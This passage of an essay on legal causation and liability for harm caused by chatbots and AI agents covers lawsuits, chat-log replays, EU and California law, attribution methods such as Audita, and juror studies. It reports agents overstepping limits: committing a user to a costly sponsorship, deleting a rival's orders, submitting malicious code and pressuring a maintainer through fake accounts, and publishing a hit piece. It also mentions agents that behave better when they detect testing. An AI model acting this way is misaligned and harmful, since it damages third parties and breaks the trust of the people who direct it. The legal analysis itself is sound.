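Courts can sometimes act without deciding whether a chatbot caused an injury. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge temporarily ordered OpenAI to keep blocking the account of a man accused of using ChatGPT to harass his former girlfriend (Bloomberg Law, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). In October eight states sued OpenAI, mainly claiming that it made unfounded promises of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). A state could prove that such a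 promise was false without proving why any one person died.

### What a chat log can prove

Courts already use messages between people to decide what led to a suicide. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), Massachusetts's highest court upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had urged her boyfriend by text to kill himself. He began an attempt in his truck but got out, and she told him by phone to get back in. The trial judge found that his getting out broke the chain of causation from her earlier texts, and that her instruction to get back in was the legal cause of his death. The call was not recorded, so the proof of what she said came from a message she later sent to a friend.

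A chatbot's log would contain the instruction itself. An investigator can check who first mentioned a victim, a date or a method, and what the user wrote after each reply. The log has to be complete, because excerpts can make the chatbot look more or less responsible than it was. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the Raines' complaint quoted selected parts of the chats, while the Adams estate alleges that OpenAI has refused to hand over all of Soelberg's chats. Even a complete log omits what the user did in other apps or accounts, and everything they didn't type.

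An investigator can also replay the conversation, which is impossible with a human adviser. This requires the same version of the model, the same hidden instructions and whatever the service had stored about the user. Replies vary by chance, so the investigator has to run each message many times, with and without the safeguard that a careful company would have used.

The replay works only up to the first changed reply. The man wrote his next message in response to what he had read, and nobody knows what he would have done after a refusal. He might have rephrased the question, opened another chatbot or found a forum where people agreed with him. A second model could play his part, but it would show only what someone with a similar record might say.

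Suppose the shopkeeper's lawyers replay the decisive message 200 times with the safeguard, and 190 of the replies challenge the man's belief in the plot. Other evidence suggests a 60% chance that he would not then have found the same encouragement elsewhere, and an 80% chance that without any such encouragement he would not have attacked:

0.95 × 0.60 × 0.80 ≈ 46%

The claim fails. But if his browsing records show that he never visited forums, and this raises the 60% to 75%, the result is 57% and the claim succeeds. The replay is the same in both cases, so the different outcome comes from the evidence about the man.

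| Claim | What the claimant needs to show | What the company will argue |
|---|---|---|
| The replies encouraged him | With careful replies, he would not have attacked | He already meant to attack, or would have found agreement elsewhere |
| The replies gave him practical help | After a refusal, he would not have found the help in time | He would have found it with a search |
| The company didn't tell the police | The police would have stopped him | They would have lacked grounds to act, or acted without success |
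| The company let a banned user return | A working ban would have prevented the attack | He would have used another chatbot |

Practical facts are usually easy to get elsewhere. The man could have learned when the shop was quiet by standing across the street. It is harder to replace a chatbot that spends months agreeing with a user personally, or one that gives advice fitted to a particular crime. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" to help her murder him. If the allegations are true, a search engine would have been a poor substitute for the chatbot.

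It also matters whether the other source actually encouraged the man or only could have. If a forum gave him the same encouragement, and either the forum or the chatbot would have been enough to cause the harm, a California judge can leave the but-for test out of the jury's instructions. If he would have turned to a forum only if the chatbot had refused, the test applies and the company may win.

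A claim that harm resulted from a failure to warn the police takes more steps to prove, and a chat log can't supply the evidence for most of them. In *Tarasoff*, the psychologist did tell the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go. In Tumbler Ridge, police had visited the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once taken guns away but later returned them. A report from OpenAI might have led them to act, or they might have filed it without acting.

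### If courts followed the Buffalo ruling

New York's decision in *Patterson* doesn't bind courts in California, Florida or British Columbia, but OpenAI could ask them to follow it. The Florida State and Tumbler Ridge attacks were also mass shootings, and a court that considers the Buffalo attack too extraordinary to be foreseeable could reach the same conclusion about them. If it ruled that way as a matter of law, the plaintiffs would lose before they obtained OpenAI's internal records.

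The ruling wouldn't help OpenAI against the Raines, because the majority limited it to harm that reached the plaintiffs through someone else. It also fits the killings less well than it appears to, because the company's own system wrote the words in a chatbot case, whereas other people wrote the racist posts in Buffalo. Judge Halligan worried about basing liability on a correlation between using a service and violence, but a chat log can show what one attacker asked and what the chatbot answered.

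Halligan treated the Buffalo gunman's long preparation as a reason to dismiss the claim. If a user prepares an attack in conversation with a chatbot, the preparation is still evidence that the user chose freely, but it may also have given enough warning to make the attack foreseeable.

The ruling fits Tumbler Ridge least well, since OpenAI had noticed the shooter and closed the account months before the shooting. The Florida State suits are closer to Buffalo, unless the plaintiffs show that the conversations revealed the gunman's plan and that OpenAI knew, or should have known, what was in them.

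## Attributing harm done by AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools with limited supervision. A chatbot's advice hurts a third party only if someone acts on it, but an agent can itself send messages, spend money and run code.

Suppose the owner of a rival shop tells an AI agent to bring him more customers. Overnight, the agent breaks into the shopkeeper's website and deletes a week of orders. The rival never asked for that, and no person decided anything between his request and the damage.

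### Before, after and beside the agent

A person can be involved at three points, and the main question about causation differs between them.

| Where the person stands | Example | What an investigator has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent, giving the goal | The rival asks for more customers, and the agent deletes the orders | Whether the harmful means came from the request or from the agent's design |
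| After the agent, acting on its words or money | The agent gets someone to cut the power to the shop | Whether that person would have acted anyway, and how free and informed the act was |
| Beside the agent, approving its steps | The rival clicks "approve" on a list that includes the deletion | Whether he would have refused if he had understood, and whether refusing would have stopped it |

Meta, Google and Reddit won the Buffalo case by arguing that a later human choice broke the chain of causation. A company can't argue this if the only person involved gave the agent its goal at the start. The dispute is then about how the agent pursued that goal. The rival will say that he asked only for customers, and the company will say that the agent would have done nothing without his request. Both are right, because the deletion depended on both the request and the agent's design.

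*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a real case of this kind. A man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. When he said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

Even a well-made agent sometimes makes harmful mistakes, as Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, points out, so a victim can't easily show that a more careful developer would have prevented a particular one. Replays can help, because an investigator can run an agent thousands of times. Suppose that in 10,000 replays of the rival's request, the agent deletes the orders 30 times. If it has to ask before changing anything on someone else's website, it deletes them 6 times. If instead the rival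 adds "stay within the law" to his request, it deletes them 27 times. The earlier formula for the probability of causation then gives:

- missing safeguard: (30 − 6)/30 = 80%
- careless request: (30 − 27)/30 = 10%

On these invented figures, the shopkeeper has a good case against the company and a poor one against the rival. The formula assumes that neither change would ever cause a deletion. Unlike a replayed chat, these replays also require an accurate copy of the shopkeeper's website as it was that night.

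When a person acts after the agent, the company can again argue that a human decision broke the chain of causation. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, an agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted, but if the maintainer had given in, that decision would have been a step between the agent's actions and any damage.

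The protection such a decision gives the company depends on how the agent obtained it. If the agent falsely tells an electrician that the shopkeeper ordered the power cut, the electrician is like the nurse who injects poison because someone switched the labels, and the electrician's involvement does little to protect the company. If the agent pays a man who knows the job is sabotage, the man acts freely, and the shopkeeper would have to argue that the agent's design was careless partly because the agent might hire people to commit crimes.

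An agent can also approach far more people than a human plotter could. If it writes to 10,000 people who each have a 1 in 5,000 chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agrees is about 86%. The earlier statistical argument about foreseeability applies to agents too.

Courts expect more of professionals. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the court sanctioned lawyers who filed a brief citing court decisions invented by ChatGPT and kept defending the decisions after others had questioned whether they existed. Yao would make the developer share responsibility if the software, without any warning, presented invented decisions as ones it had looked up.

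A person can approve an agent's action during the task while deciding very little. Suppose the rival receives 200 requests in an evening and approves each within two seconds, including one to "update external order records". His click is weak evidence that he wanted the deletion. Refusing might not have prevented it either, since an agent that can't use one route may find another. But if the request stated plainly that the agent would delete a competitor's orders, his approval makes him responsible for the means as well as the goal.

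### What the law provides

California's AB 316, which became law in October 2025, bars a company or anyone else who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system acted by itself. The victim must still prove causation, and defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault. The law also covers the shopkeeper's rival, as a user, so he and the company can blame each other but not the agent.

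The European Union has gone further. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The directive also tells courts when to presume these things:

- They presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.
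- They presume causation if the victim has shown a defect and the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they presume a defect, causation or both once the victim has shown that it is likely.

The company can rebut each presumption. The presumption about causation helps victims most when no person acts after the agent. If a delivery robot with faulty sensors runs someone over, the injury is typical of the defect, but a man taking money to cut a cable is not a typical result of faulty software. The directive still helps victims when another person is involved, because the company owes them the full amount even if that person's act and a defect both caused the damage.

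Its main weakness is that it covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property and data, with exceptions for business use. The shopkeeper's orders were business data, and the man in Davos lost only money, so both would have to rely on other law.

The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for claims based on carelessness. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output, though the victim would still have had to show that the output caused the damage. The draft did not cover harm done by people who acted after considering an AI system's advice, because its drafters thought such harm could already be traced to those people. Most of the chatbot suits described earlier would probably have fallen outside it. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, leaving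 claims based on carelessness to each country's law.

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported in December 2026 that a US discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This rule seems to fit the case of the deleted orders well. It fits less well when the agent persuades or pays someone to act, because the harmful action is then partly that person's. Courts would also have to decide whose intentions count if the user wanted the harm and the developer didn't.

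### Three ways to assign responsibility

Yao proposes that courts look at the harmful step in the agent's log and ask four questions:

1. Did a person set a goal?
2. Does a chain of stated subgoals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's permissions?
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as one that was irreversible or affected outsiders, without asking for confirmation?

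If the agent caused harm by pursuing the user's goal in a way the user hadn't authorised, Yao compares it to an independent contractor, whose client generally isn't liable for how the contractor does the job. If the harmful step served some other goal, Yao compares the agent to an employee on a "frolic", who has abandoned the employer's business. In both cases, responsibility shifts away from the user towards the companies that built or deployed the agent, though a user who knowingly gave it broad authority may still share the fault.

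These comparisons explain why the user might not pay, but not why the developer should. Human contractors pay for the harm they cause, as do employees who cause harm while acting outside their job for personal reasons. An agent can't pay, so Yao has to rely on product liability and negligence to hold the developer liable.

The question about connecting steps is also hard to answer, because almost anything can serve a goal as broad as "bring me more customers". The subgoals in the log may be as unreliable as the written reasoning described earlier.

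Clear answers to all four questions don't settle causation, because a missing confirmation step made a difference only if the user would have refused. The man in Davos almost certainly would have, since he couldn't afford the sponsorship. Yao's other example is less clear. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a "hit piece" about him after he rejected its code. The person running the agent had reportedly told it to find bugs, respond to comments and write a blog, and didn't read the post before it appeared. We can't tell from the agent's log whether that particular person would have stopped it.

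*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) looks for evidence of human fault in how an AI agent works. It treats the goal built into the agent as evidence of the makers' intent, the agent's predictions as evidence of what they could foresee, and its safeguards as evidence of their care. It then draws a graph of the people, companies and agents involved and weights each link, for example as heavy, moderate or light.

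In an example from Mukherjee and Chang, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. If the developer had ranked speed above legal compliance, and the log showed that the agent predicted infringement and carried on, Mukherjee and Chang would give heavy weight to the developer's link to the agent and light weight to the innocent user's.

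Lawyers can use the method to decide which documents to request. But the weights reflect how badly someone behaved more than how much difference the behaviour made. For example, a developer may have ignored ten warnings about a safeguard that would not have prevented this harm. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that courts still have to establish causation. They would also count what a model learned from its training data as evidence of what its developer could foresee, and they leave it to the courts to set a limit. Without one, almost everything would be foreseeable to the developer of a model trained on much of the internet, because that data covers almost every crime.

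Herbosch thinks ordinary product liability can cover harm done by AI agents if courts refine it. Under current US law, a harmful output usually counts as a design defect, so the victim has to show that the developer could reasonably have chosen a safer design. Herbosch would treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect, like a cracked bottle, for which the maker is liable however careful it was. Where a person could do the same job, Herbosch would also have courts consider whether the safer design was to use no AI.

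When causation is uncertain, Herbosch suggests borrowing from medical cases, in which some courts compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery. If there is a 38% chance that a missing safeguard would have prevented the harm, the victim might receive 38% of the damages instead of nothing. This would avoid the odd results of an all-or-nothing threshold at 50%, but courts have mostly confined this approach to medicine.

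Herbosch also expects intervening acts to matter little in AI cases, because the law already recognises that one party's carelessness can enable another's. That is reasonable when a user fails to supervise an agent, but it looks too optimistic for deliberate crimes, since New York's highest court has now dismissed the Buffalo claims on the ground of an intervening act.

Of the three approaches, Herbosch's would require the least change from courts, which already use most of it. Yao's four questions are more useful to an investigator who has a log to read, provided the investigator also asks whether the missing safeguard would have changed the outcome.

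### When several agents are involved

Companies increasingly use teams of agents that give each other instructions. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system for working out which agent caused an accident. Each agent signs its messages, lists the earlier messages it is responding to and states the effect it intends. The system seals the record so that later changes are detectable.

Suppose a robot cart in a warehouse hits a worker. A stock agent and a delivery agent had each told the cart to cross the aisle, and either command alone would have made it cross. A cleaning agent sent the same command, but the cart had locked that agent out. A safety agent should have ordered the cart to halt but didn't. Audita would proceed in three steps.

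The gate discards every command that had no effect on the accident, including the cleaning agent's command, although its text is identical to that of the other two.

**Grade.** It looks for sets of changes that would have prevented the injury, with no unnecessary change in any set. Ordering the halt would have been enough alone. Without the halt, both remaining commands would have had to go. Each agent's grade is the degree of responsibility described earlier, which in a simple case like this is:

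grade = 1/(number of changes in the smallest such set that includes the agent)

The safety agent therefore gets 1, and the stock and delivery agents get 1/2 each.

To certify causes, Audita reruns the incident once with the halt added and once with both commands removed. If the injury still happens in a rerun, Audita doesn't report the cause tested in that rerun.

The system also checks whether each agent broke a duty registered in advance. For example, the stock and cleaning agents might have ignored a notice that the aisle was closed, while the delivery agent never received it.

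| Agent | Grade | Broke a duty? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 | Yes, by doing nothing | Culpable |
| Stock | 1/2 | Yes | Culpable |
| Delivery | 1/2 | No | Involved but not culpable |
| Cleaning | 0 | Yes | Broke a duty but didn't cause the injury |

A simple but-for test would have cleared the stock agent, because the cart would have crossed anyway. "Culpable" describes only the agent's conduct, so a court would still have to decide which company was responsible for the agent.

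Separating causation from duty also protects agents that others have framed. A malicious agent can choose to send a harmful command only after it sees a message from an innocent agent, which makes that message a but-for cause of the harm. In 600 simulated attacks, Audita gave the innocent agent a grade of 1 every time but never found it culpable.

Du and Chen tested the method on teams of language models solving school maths problems. In 95% to 98% of the failures, the agent that made the mistake shared responsibility with another that had a duty to prevent the failure but didn't. A report that names only one culprit is therefore usually incomplete. They also simulated 300 accidents in which nobody was at fault. Language models given the records named a culprit in every run, even though the instructions allowed them to answer "none", while Audita never named one. Investigators shouldn't rely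 only on a chatbot's reading of a log to decide who caused the harm.

The method has serious limits:

- Someone has to write the duties. Changing only the duties, with the same causal facts, changed who was culpable in 69.8% of cases.
- An agent can follow every rule and still make a harmful mistake. Du and Chen prove that no standard based only on the record can catch all such mistakes without also condemning agents that followed their rules.
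- The system can't see influence outside the record. When the researchers moved 31% of the coordination elsewhere, some responsibility disappeared from view, though the system didn't blame anyone else for it.
- It handles only events that happen at a definite moment, so it could not assess a girl's gradually worsening depression.
- The tests used simulated accidents, modelled on 42 public records of real ones, and no physical robots.

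Replays are also exact only if the model behaves identically each time. For the many models that don't, Audita compares how often the harm occurs with and without the change, and reports a cause only if the observed drop is at least:

required margin + 2 × √(ln(4/α)/(2n))

Here α is the accepted chance of a false report and n is the number of replays of each version. With α at 5%, the drop has to exceed the margin by 21 percentage points for 200 replays of each version, or by 9 points for 1,000. The advantage disappears if nobody can replay the incident. On a public collection of 184 such logs, a reduced version of Audita identified the responsible agent 41% of the time, and language models that only read the logs identified it 41% to 51% of the time.

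### How ordinary people assign blame

Jurors decide many of these cases in the US, so it matters how people without legal training judge them. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had British and American participants read short stories in which someone hacks bank accounts. The participants rated each party separately, from 0 to 100, on how far it caused the losses.

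When a user asked an AI system to make money and it chose to hack accounts, people rated the AI 80.4 and the user 42.2. When the user also told it to hack accounts, they rated the AI 62.2 and the user 82. The ratings hardly changed when the AI had chosen the goal as well as the means. People seem to care most about who chose the harmful means, and this is also the main point in dispute when nobody acts after the agent.

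The researchers then swapped the roles. When an AI told a person to hack the accounts and the person did, participants rated the person at about 83 and the AI at about 57. When the AI only told the person to make money, the gap widened to roughly 92 against 26. A company whose agent persuades someone to commit a crime can therefore expect jurors to blame that person more than the agent, even without a legal argument about intervening acts.

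The way a lawyer describes the system can also change the ratings. In one version, the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned and a tool that carried out the plan. The rating of the user who had only asked for money fell from 50.9 to 25.0, although the user had done the same thing. Adding a developer who had skipped security tests also lowered the user's rating, while the AI's stayed about the same.

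A jury can't make an AI system pay, so Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people reassign the blame they place on one. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as an AI system that deleted a business's data. The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself, and 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then told them that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

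Three participants began with the same division in a case about a leaked manuscript. The table shows how two of them reassigned the AI's 15% in different ways, and how the third answered.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| The company takes over the AI's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
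| The third participant's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

If a victim loses $100,000, raising their share of the fault from 10% to 25% would reduce their damages by $15,000 in a state that reduces damages in proportion to the victim's fault. In a state that bars victims who were at all at fault from recovering damages, the victim would get nothing in either case.

Of the answers that had blamed the AI, 73% moved some of its share of the blame to the victim or the user instead of giving it all to the company, and 27% gave the victim or the user more than a proportional increase. The 27% figure is better evidence of a bias, because a proportional increase is hard to call unfair unless the company should answer for everything its AI does. Many people think it should, just as an employer answers for its employees.

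Nguyen and colleagues suggest that careless companies and users should each be liable for all the damages the victim can recover. The victim could then collect from the company if the user had no money, but the rule wouldn't help when blame shifts to the victim, as it did in some cases.

Both studies used short written stories with undisputed facts. Real jurors hear witnesses and lawyers and discuss the case for days, so the percentages may be different in a trial. The studies are still a good reason for a judge to tell jurors early that the AI isn't a party and to ask them separately about each company's and each person's conduct.

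### Records and tests that a developer would need

Nobody can collect most of this evidence after the harm. A developer who wants a later investigator to be able to tell what an agent caused would need to keep:

1. **The instructions and permissions.** These include the user's exact words, the company's hidden instructions, spending limits and a note of who set each one. Without them, nobody can separate the user's contribution from the company's.
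2. **Every action and its result.** The log should show which message led to which action and whether the action took effect. A command that never arrived can look identical to one that did the damage.
3. **What the user saw when approving a step.** A record that says only "approved" is nearly useless. The investigator needs the screen itself, the time the user spent on it and the number of other requests that day.
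4. **Messages and payments to outsiders.** Since nobody can replay a person, these are the best evidence of whether the agent deceived, paid or persuaded someone.
5. **A version that still runs.** The investigator needs the same model, settings and tools, with copies of what websites and other services returned. A company that deletes an old model also deletes the means of testing what it would have done.
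6. **Warnings and the decisions that followed.** Test reports show what the company knew and which precautions it considered.

The company that might have to pay usually controls these records. Yao therefore wants logs that reveal tampering, and would let courts hold missing logs against whoever controlled the logging. EU law creates similar pressure by presuming a defect when a company fails to disclose evidence. The EU's AI Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but an ordinary event log may not contain enough for a replay. Complete logs also raise privacy problems, since an agent that reads someone's email will record a great deal about people who never agreed to it.

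Before release, the developer should run the agent many times on ordinary, harmless goals and count how often it chooses harmful means. The developer should repeat the runs with each safeguard removed in turn and, as with the features of a recommender, with several removed at once. It should also refuse the agent's requests and see whether the agent finds another way to do the same thing. To test approvals, it could add an obviously harmful step to the list a test user is asked to approve and measure how often people notice.

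It takes many test runs to show that a harm is rare. If an agent does no harm in n independent runs, the developer can be 95% confident only that its true rate of harm is below about 3/n. Showing that an agent deletes someone else's data less than once in 10,000 tasks therefore takes about 30,000 runs with no such deletion. Even then, the result applies only to tasks like those tested, and an agent that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use.
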